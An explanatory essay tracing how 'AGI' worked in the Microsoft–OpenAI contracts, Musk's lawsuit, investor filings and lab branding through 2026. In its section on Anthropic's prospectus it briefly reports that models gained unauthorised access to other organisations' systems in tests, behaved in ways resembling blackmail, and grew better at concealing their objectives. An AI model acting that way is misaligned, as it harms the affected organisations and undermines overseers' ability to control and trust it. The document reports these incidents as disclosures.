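There was also a reasonable case for letting a board judge whether AGI had been reached. In 2019 nobody knew what the first AGI would look like, and a system that wasn't AGI might have passed a fixed list of tests. Courts regularly apply open standards such as "reasonable care", but they have precedents and independent judges. OpenAI's board had no precedents to follow and was not independent of OpenAI, one of the two parties to the contract.

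The exclusion also kept AGI from Microsoft while OpenAI's own for-profit arm could still have sold it. The arrangement depended on how well the nonprofit's directors would resist pressure, and events in November 2023 tested them severely. They dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday night he was back with a new board. In between, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, exchanged messages about who should sit on it. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified in 2026 that he had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later became a director.

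Nadella said that people at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. But Microsoft had still influenced who would decide when it lost access to OpenAI's models. Nadella also testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Without staff, the directors would have had to rely on the company's own researchers to tell them whether a model was AGI.

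### The profit test of 2023

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The companies signed a new agreement with the 2023 investment but did not publish its definition of AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported (as quoted by Willison) that under this agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI had given to investors put that total at about $100 billion.

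Many people took this to mean that the companies had redefined AGI as a sum of money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes the same report more carefully. In its account, the companies kept the old definition and added the profit requirement, so a system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn that sum.

The court filings help to explain the figure. Each of Microsoft's investments had its own limit:

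| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion |

GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion, so most of the reported $100 billion would have gone to Microsoft. In practice, the requirement seems to have meant that OpenAI could not leave the partnership by declaring AGI until it could pay Microsoft in full.

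OpenAI's target may also have risen each year, if it depended on what investors were owed. The $60 billion limit was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, so four increases would have taken it to $60 \times 1.2^4 \approx 124$ billion dollars, and Microsoft's total to about $156 billion.

The profit requirement makes more sense as an addition to the charter's definition than on its own. As the only measure of general intelligence, it would be absurd, since Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. But a machine that could outperform people at most valuable work should be able to earn that much, which is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. The requirement would therefore seldom have delayed a declaration of genuine AGI, and it gave Microsoft a strong defence against a declaration about anything less.

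The reported definition still required judgement, because it concerned the *ability* to generate profits, and someone would have had to forecast what a new system could earn. OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. Its board could have argued that a new model would change this, and Microsoft could have replied that start-ups routinely make such claims.

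### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and the two companies signed a new agreement on 28 October. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms.

OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. The companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria, an omission that The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella showed that they had no shared definition. An independent panel's verdict is harder to manipulate than an interested party's, but without a published definition the panel would have had to choose one, and the case of GPT-6 Astra suggests that this choice could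 have determined the verdict.

Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft would also end when the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, and remain the only cloud provider through which developers could reach OpenAI's models, until AGI.

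Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and the limits on its returns were removed. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The announcement lists this as a change, so the earlier contract had evidently restricted it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to a limit on computing power. OpenAI said the limit was much larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

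These terms removed most of the original reason for the clause. In 2019 OpenAI had said, in effect, that AGI was too important to license to Microsoft, but six years later Microsoft had a licence to AGI through 2032. The remaining parts of the clause concerned exclusivity, trade secrets and payments, which are ordinary commercial matters.

### April 2026: dates replace the trigger

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing between them had changed. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

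The arrangement lasted two more months, until OpenAI (2026) published new terms on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit that The Information reported was $38 billion. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by selling OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. That share had been 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

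The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reached the same conclusion. The inference is strong for the payments and for the licence to models and products. The announcement does not mention the research rights, which had also depended on the panel, but Brockman said in September 2026 that no contract depended on the term "AGI" any longer.

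### Four hypothetical declarations

If OpenAI had declared AGI in the same words at four different times, the result for Microsoft would have been very different each time.

| Date of declaration | Who decides | Test | What Microsoft loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI's board | outperforms people at most economically valuable work | rights to the new system and later models |
| 2024 | OpenAI's board, open to challenge by Microsoft | reportedly the same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | probably nothing, because the profit test fails |
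| December 2025 | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | undisclosed | nothing if the panel refuses; otherwise exclusivity, research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| May 2026 | nobody | none | nothing |

If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in late 2022, Microsoft would have kept GPT-3 and its claim to a share of future profits, but not the successors to ChatGPT. Microsoft could have sued with a good argument, since ChatGPT plainly did not outperform people at most valuable work. A court might still have hesitated to overrule the board, because the contract left the decision to it. The declaration would also have hurt OpenAI, which would have had full rights to models it could not afford to run. Microsoft was about to invest another $10 billion, and OpenAI was so short of computers that, as Altman told Nadella early in 2023, it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign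 up for ChatGPT.

OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion in 2023 and passed $20 billion in 2025, so in 2024 a claim that its systems could generate $100 billion in profits would have been about the distant future. According to The Decoder, one of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which might also have protected Microsoft. That is hard to reconcile with reports of how worried Microsoft was a few months later, and it is impossible to tell which account is right without the contract.

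December 2025 is the only case in which declaring AGI might have led to an orderly decision. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it, since verification would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's losses would have been limited because it would have kept the models and its stake in OpenAI.

**May 2026.** Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and its payments through 2030, whatever OpenAI builds or announces.

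### How the clause became a bargaining tool

Microsoft's executives were not thinking much about AGI when they accepted the exclusion. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, told colleagues that he had visited OpenAI a year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". They invested the following year for other reasons. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and become "very, very worried". Hood expected the real money to come from selling cloud services to OpenAI. (Bill Gates thought that Microsoft should build its own AI instead.)

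Multiplying the chance of a declaration by the value of the rights that would end gives a rough estimate of the clause's cost. In 2019 both numbers looked small. Months of negotiation over a precise definition would have cost more than the clause seemed likely to, and it was hard to tell from GPT-2 what to test.

OpenAI had stronger reasons to like a vague definition of AGI. In March 2018, Scott had wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans, since he could not imagine that they had meant to fund "a closed, for profit thing". Because the licence excluded AGI, OpenAI could tell donors and recruits that it had sold only the by-products of its mission. A loose definition also let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached. Both companies could sign because Microsoft expected the technology of the next few years to matter more, while OpenAI expected later technology to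 matter more.

Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products and gave OpenAI computers that Microsoft's own AI teams wanted. Nadella called this "a massive dependency" in trial testimony in 2026. In an April 2022 email, he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI would become the next Microsoft. Testimony at the same trial put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026). By the end of 2025, OpenAI's commitments made up about $280 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. The models were also improving quickly enough to make declaring AGI seem possible, though still not obviously correct.

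By 2025 each company could block something the other needed. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the capital in the original partnership, so it had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not complete its conversion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. OpenAI's best response was the clause that gave it the power to declare AGI, which Fortune (2025) describes as a possible point of leverage. Fortune also says that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration, and Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* reported the same speculation.

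Such a threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. A declaration of AGI in mid-2025 would have been hard to defend under the charter's definition, and almost impossible under the reported profit test. But Microsoft would have faced years of litigation about the meaning of "most economically valuable work", with its access to new models in doubt throughout, so it had reason to make concessions. In October both sides made them. Microsoft approved the conversion, and OpenAI gave up the right to decide alone whether it had reached AGI.

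OpenAI and Microsoft removed what remained of the clause in April 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI wanted to offer its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might breach their existing contract. Siegler, a technology commentator, concluded that Microsoft let OpenAI sell through Amazon because OpenAI had finally agreed to drop the clause. Neither company has confirmed this, but it fits the published terms, which gave OpenAI access to other clouds but ended its chance to stop the payments early by reaching AGI.

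The clause also made it harder to interpret what the two companies said about AGI. In February 2025 Nadella dismissed the idea that a company could award itself an AGI milestone. He may well have been right, but Microsoft would have wanted him to say so either way. Altman's remark that August that AGI was "not a super useful term" is slightly better evidence of what he believed, because OpenAI was then negotiating with Microsoft and benefited from the threat of declaring AGI. The Decoder found it ironic that both men belittled a word on which their contracts depended. It is less ironic than it looks, because people who have had to write a contract around AGI have more reason than most to find the term unhelpful.

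Much of this would have happened without the term AGI. A fast-growing supplier with a powerful investor usually wants to renegotiate, and OpenAI would have wanted more cloud providers and a new corporate structure even if the 2019 licence had expired on a fixed date. Using the term AGI also gave one party a way out of the contract, because it could claim at any time to have reached AGI. The companies removed that way out by using dates and sums of money instead, which a court can check.

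### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk tried to use the clause even though he was not a party to the contract. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. If he had won, a judge would have declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, although its board had not done so. He withdrew the suit that June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

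In his complaint, as published by HackerNoon, Musk alleged that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and then begun to lock the technology down for personal gain. He gave GPT-4 as his example and cited the "Sparks" paper by Microsoft's own researchers as evidence.

Musk was clever to cite Microsoft's own scientists, since the company could hardly call them unqualified. But they had called GPT-4 an incomplete version of AGI, which is a poor match for the contract's definition of a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. His claim was reasonable under a loose scientific sense of AGI, such as DeepMind's "Emerging AGI", but weak under the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed.

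The case that reached trial was about Musk's donations to OpenAI rather than AGI. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss it, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. Claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment went forward, as did a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties. The parties disputed whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders had misled him, and whether he had sued in time. He sought up to $134 billion.

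The trial began on 27 April 2026, the day the companies announced the end of the clause. Musk testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment had persuaded him that OpenAI's leaders "were really trying to steal the charity". OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) maintained that its single mission since its founding had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. Both sides appealed to this goal but disagreed about which of them had betrayed it.

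Lawyers made their closing arguments on 14 May to a jury that would vote before the judge made a final decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge needed to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, because a charity's leaders can mislead a donor whether or not they have built what he paid for. Rocket Drew of The Information published an article that day aptly titled *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. No court ever ruled on the claim that GPT-4 was AGI, which had made Musk's first suit famous.

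### A warning to investors and a condition for Amazon

OpenAI also used the term in its for-profit arm's operating agreement, which sets out investors' rights. In a notice there, later reproduced on its website, the company advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it might be difficult to know what role money would play "in a post-AGI world".

The notice was a risk warning rather than another AGI clause, since the arrival of AGI would not change anyone's rights under it. In practice, it made it harder for a disappointed investor to claim to have been misled, and OpenAI did not need to define AGI for that purpose. The notice seems odd alongside the limits on investors' returns, which ran to tens of billions of dollars and would have been pointless if the founders had been sure that money would soon stop mattering.

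In February 2026 Amazon said that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to press reports, part of the money would follow only if OpenAI reached AGI or listed its shares on a stock exchange. Reaching AGI would have obliged Amazon to pay, whereas under the earlier clause it had meant that Microsoft lost rights. In both cases OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and its investor had a reason to object.

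It is unclear from the reports how that agreement defines AGI, but the definition matters much less because a stock exchange listing would also meet the condition. A listing happens publicly on a particular day, and no panel of experts has to confirm it. If OpenAI could obtain the money by listing its shares, it would have little reason to dispute whether a model was AGI, unless it needed the money before it was ready to list.

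## 2023 to 2026: investors, the financial press and company filings adopt the word

Microsoft and Amazon had lawyers to work out how AGI would affect their investments, but most other investors met the term in newspapers and executives' speeches, usually without a definition. In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, the Financial Times published a long essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI start-ups. Hogarth explained AGI but called it "God-like AI" because he thought a three-letter abbreviation did not convey what was at stake. His essay, an early introduction to AGI for a financial audience, was written as a warning by an investor who wanted the laboratories to slow down, although he stood to profit if they didn't.

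By October 2025 the term was more familiar. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) described AGI as a former "fringe idea" that had become "a rallying cry for leading AI labs". The explainer linked it to the hundreds of billions of dollars that American and Chinese companies had invested in data centres, chips and staff since the release of ChatGPT. Companies were citing AGI as a reason for spending investors' money, so investors now had a practical reason to learn the term.

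Some definitions of AGI were made for a business audience. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang about AGI, defined as an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang said AGI in this sense already existed, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) pointed out that few AI researchers accept this definition.

Good yearly counts of "AGI" in news stories or earnings calls (in which executives discuss results with analysts) are as scarce as they are for research papers, so it is hard to tell how quickly the term spread. Company filings provide better numerical evidence. The clearest evidence from speech comes from a few executives who used the term to explain very large investments.

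### Meta, SoftBank and Stargate

On 18 January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. He told The Verge that he had no pithy definition of AGI and that the important part to him was its breadth. DeepMind had pursued the same goal inside Google for ten years, but Zuckerberg was the chief executive of a listed company that made nearly all its money from advertising. He also said that Meta would own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would cost about $10 billion at roughly $30,000 each.

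Zuckerberg's reasons included recruitment, since he thought many of the best researchers wanted to work on the more ambitious problems. Twenty years earlier, a researcher who talked about building thinking machines might have put off an employer. Now an employer was talking about them to attract researchers. (Meta's chief AI scientist was still Yann LeCun, who had said he hated the phrase.)

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted in October 2023 that AGI would arrive within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, a level that most researchers would call superintelligence. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, he used "artificial super intelligence" for something 10,000 times smarter than people, which he also expected within ten years, and said he had been born to bring it about. He did not explain how to measure either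 multiple.

Son had a financial interest in such forecasts, because SoftBank owned about 90% of the chip designer Arm, whose shares would benefit from demand for AI. But he also risked a great deal of money on them, which suggests that he wasn't using AGI purely as a sales pitch. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and later that year it sold its whole stake in Nvidia to help pay for its AI investments.

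On 21 January 2025, Son joined Sam Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture formed to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Altman spoke of AGI being built in America, and Son said it was coming "very, very soon". OpenAI had left the term out of its founding announcement in 2015, but Altman, its chief executive, was now in effect using it to explain the project.

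SoftBank's shares rose by about 10% the next day. The rise is weak evidence that investors cared about AGI, since they had also just learned about the planned spending and the president's support for it.

### Twenty-nine companies

The investment-advice company The Motley Fool has made the most direct attempt to count the term in filings. In its *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), Jack Caporal found 29 companies that had used AGI-related language in at least one document filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, since January 2023. He also checked the annual reports that the 515 large companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes filed in 2026. Of these, 437 mentioned AI, but only Meta's used AGI-related language.

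Eight of the 29 companies started using such language in the thirty months to June 2025, and the other 21 in the roughly sixteen months after that, about five times the earlier rate. Thousands of companies file with the SEC, so 29 is still a tiny share.

The count covers more than the term AGI. Caporal's example from Meta's annual report defines *superintelligence* as AI that surpasses human intelligence, so even that one case among the 515 may not involve "AGI" itself. Meta renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025, and Zuckerberg said in an earnings release that July that he was excited to build "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". Some of the increase since then may reflect the popularity of the newer word.

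Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. Companies are just as positive about AI in general. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-Ks, the reports companies file about important events during the year, and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive. The split over AGI therefore probably reflects how companies write to investors and has little to do with AGI itself.

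According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), 55 companies in the S&P 500 used AI-related terms in their annual reports for 2019, mostly where they described their business. By 2024 the number was 444, and most of the discussion had moved to the section on risks. The term "AGI" could follow the same path, entering filings as a selling point and later becoming a standard warning. Yearly counts of where it appears in filings would show whether this is happening, and would not be difficult to produce, since *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) comes with a public tool for extracting passages on a chosen topic from SEC filings.

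### Why executives say more than their companies file

The absences from the annual reports are more surprising than the one exception. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs a Chief AGI Scientist. Amazon had named a group Artificial General Intelligence, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on AGI until April 2026. Yet by Caporal's count, none of the three used the term in its annual report that year.

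US law gives companies a reason to be careful. A company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its annual report. The rules are stricter for a registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors who buy those shares can sue over an important false statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company has almost no defence.

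Interviews and social media posts fall under general anti-fraud rules, which are harder to use because an investor must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" because they assume no reasonable investor relies on it. When Huang wrote on X in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he gave no definition, so it would be very hard to prove his statement false. If Nvidia made the same statement in an annual report, the SEC would have reason to ask the company what it meant by AGI and what evidence it had.

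Earnings releases fall in between because companies normally "furnish" them to the SEC instead of formally filing them, which carries less liability. So it makes sense that Zuckerberg's enthusiasm appeared in one.

But fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation. Bloomberg Law counted only 23 AI-related actions that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000, and only three involved public companies, all small. Most large companies also have nothing to report about AGI. A supermarket chain may need to tell investors that it uses AI to forecast demand, but it has no plans to build a machine with the full range of human abilities and no way to predict how one would affect its profits. That explanation is less convincing for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and liability probably explains more of their silence.

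### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had the same ambitions as OpenAI, filed to sell shares to the public. Such filings fall under the strictest disclosure rules. A 1995 law protects companies' forecasts if they come with proper warnings, but it does not cover a company's first public sale of shares.

Anthropic's usual term was "advanced AI". On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic stated its legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This is close to OpenAI's mission, with "advanced AI" in place of "AGI". In its main warning about catastrophe, Anthropic wrote of "sufficiently advanced AI systems". Neither passage uses "AGI", though the term may appear elsewhere in the 335-page document.

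Anthropic still made the promises that usually go with the term "AGI". In passages quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it told investors that intelligence had become "something humans can build" and that the ability to reason, analyse, decide and create was now "producible at scale". It expected this to change every part of the economy more than electricity or the internet had. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a letter in which the founders added that AI might cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

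"Advanced AI" has legal advantages over "AGI". AGI suggests a threshold, and a company that promises to reach one must eventually say whether it has. Nobody can sue Anthropic for failing to build advanced AI, because it already has. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also disliked the term AGI for years, so he may not have needed legal reasons to avoid it.

Anthropic wrote in the most quoted sentence of its prospectus that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in describing risks.

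The phrase "concerns have been raised" commits Anthropic to very little, because it is true as long as somebody is worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company played down the danger to look like a normal business. There is a good deal of evidence for this. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing's wording does not convey that estimate, which a buyer of shares would presumably want to know.

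The length of Anthropic's risk section is a poor guide to how worried the company was. The section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Meta (then Facebook), but that of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum has 50,400. Much of Anthropic's section deals with computing contracts, competitors and a dispute with the Pentagon. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

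Anthropic was much more concrete about past incidents. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It warned that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline" because they had become better at concealing their objectives. It also doubted that the insurance industry as a whole could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

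The law encourages this pattern. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a suit against Facebook partly because the company had described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it had already happened. Companies therefore have good reason to report actual incidents in detail, but can be vague about a hypothetical risk such as human extinction.

On 2 November, Anthropic added another warning, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems that then do the same. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported the new passages. Anthropic said that AI had already sped up its research more than it noticed at the time. It said it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its safety policy treats as a danger point, based on internal measurements and its expectations for the next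 generation of models. No existing model had reached that level, and Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design new models without effective human oversight.

The same report mentions the sceptical view that a prospectus is also an advertisement, and that a company may warn about a product's extraordinary power in order to sell it. Mowshowitz complains of nearly the opposite, that Anthropic made its product sound too ordinary. But he also reads self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company told investors that without it Anthropic would lose to its rivals. If he is right, the passage described both a danger and what investors were paying for, so it could have been sincere and still helped to sell shares.

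### Is AGI mainly a way to raise money?

Some critics think talk of AGI was always promotional. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender, who helped devise the octopus argument, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a mix of automation techniques. In their view, promises of AGI and warnings about it both help the companies that sell these products by making the products seem more powerful than they are, and both distract from present harms, such as the treatment of the workers who label training data.

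In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves describes how such a story could last for decades. He uses "deep hype" for long-running exaggerated promises about a technology that does not yet exist. A goal with no agreed definition or date is much harder to discredit than a gadget that disappoints its buyers. Venture capital helps to sustain the hype. Early investors can profit when later ones pay more for the same shares, even if AGI never arrives, so they have a reason to keep others interested.

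Investors may instead have been buying revenue, which was growing very fast because the models were getting better. The timing of their investments can help settle this. If the AGI story attracted them, large sums should have arrived before there was much revenue. If revenue attracted them, most of the money should have come afterwards, and prices should have fallen when growth disappointed.

| Investment | Amount | Revenue at the time |
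|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion | very little |
| Investors in Safe Superintelligence, 2024–25 | $3 billion | none |
| Investors in Anthropic, to the end of 2025 | about $30 billion | $4.6 billion in 2025 |
| Investors in Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $111 billion | $16.3 billion in six months |

Safe Superintelligence is the best example for the critics. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI and said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, with only its goal and Sutskever's research record to go on. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was different, because its executives had other reasons for investing and did not expect AGI soon.

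The prospectus figures for Anthropic reported in *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) support the reply. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Almost 80% of the money it had raised by mid-2026 came in the first six months of that year, when customers were already paying it billions. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents and made an operating profit.

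A comparison with OpenAI also suggests that the word "AGI" was not worth much on its own by mid-2026. OpenAI had used the term far more than Anthropic, yet in June 2026 Fortune (2026) cited reports that its finances were weaker than Anthropic's and its shares less in demand. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. The comparison does not refute Belsunces Gonçalves, because Anthropic told investors much the same story in other words.

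Share prices have followed earnings more closely than ambitions. Two weeks after Zuckerberg's AGI announcement in January 2024, Meta's shares rose 20% in a day, but the company had just reported much higher profits and its first dividend. In April he told investors that spending on AI would grow for some time before it brought in much money, and the shares fell about 11%. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its standards, and Parekh reports that investors began to discuss a valuation of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion instead of the earlier $2 trillion.

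Even the lower figure was 22 to 25 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much are relying on a lot of growth, and Anthropic itself expected growth to slow. Revenue explains why they trusted Anthropic more than its rivals, but they also had to form a view of how much more AI would be able to do.

The critics are most persuasive about the early years, when there was no revenue to examine and companies needed investors to pay for computers. The investors' money then paid for the models that earned the later revenue. The comparison with a con is weak here, because promising AGI could raise money that helped fulfil the promise. People who paid for Claude or ChatGPT in 2026 were mostly buying help with programming and office work, and they could cancel if it was no good.

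On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls this the largest public offering in history. The buyers had access to both the revenue figures and the warning about existential risk, and they still paid more than Anthropic had asked.

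## Mid-2025 to December 2026: laboratories reject, replace and announce AGI

In January 2025, the month of the Stargate announcement, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. In a later essay he described systems pointing towards AGI as "coming into view", according to Kahn. OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". Demis Hassabis told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in April that it would arrive within three to five years.

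By late August the mood had reversed, as Goldman (2025) describes in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Schmidt was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, and Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said AGI was overhyped.

Goldman attributes much of the change to GPT-5, which OpenAI released early that month. After Altman's January post, many people expected a breakthrough and thought GPT-5 was only a modest improvement. It was much better than GPT-4, scoring about twice as high on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues published that autumn. But OpenAI had released several models in between, so users had already seen most of the progress.

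Altman had doubts about the word "AGI" before GPT-5 came out, so disappointment with the model cannot be the whole explanation. Around the time of his January post, he told a Bloomberg interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". He apparently believed both that OpenAI could build AGI and that people no longer agreed on what it was, which may be why he added "as we have traditionally understood it".

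Max Tegmark suspected a worse motive. He runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and he told Goldman that companies wanted to avoid regulation and found it smarter to discuss AGI privately with investors. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark offered no direct evidence of this motive, and dropping the word would have done little to protect companies, since a government can regulate a dangerous model without calling it AGI.

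Google DeepMind kept the term "AGI" and tried to define it more precisely. In March 2026 it released a framework that compares an AI system with the median adult in ten mental faculties, and it offered $200,000 in prizes to outside researchers who could design better tests. Several other companies chose new terms instead.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had chosen a replacement for "AGI" before other laboratories began to back away from the term. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complained that "AGI" had gathered too much science-fiction baggage and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at ten or more times human speed.

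Amodei's standard for "powerful AI" is much higher than matching a well-educated adult or meeting DeepMind's definition of "Competent AGI", although the phrase sounds more modest than AGI. It let him forecast that such systems could arrive by 2027 without arguing about what "general" means or adopting the term most closely associated with OpenAI. But a casual reader could think it describes products already on sale.

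Mark Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", by contrast, sounds grander than what he described. In a July 2025 letter he wrote of an assistant that would know its users well and help them pursue their own goals, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what they do. He said rivals wanted instead to automate all valuable work centrally. The phrase suited a company whose advertising and devices are aimed at billions of individuals. Zuckerberg gave no test for whether Meta had built it, so nobody could show that Meta had failed.

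Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, introduced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. About a week earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone. Suleyman used the term to mean very advanced AI that always serves people, works within set limits and often concentrates on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. He also said that Microsoft would abandon its AI work if that work threatened humanity, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*.

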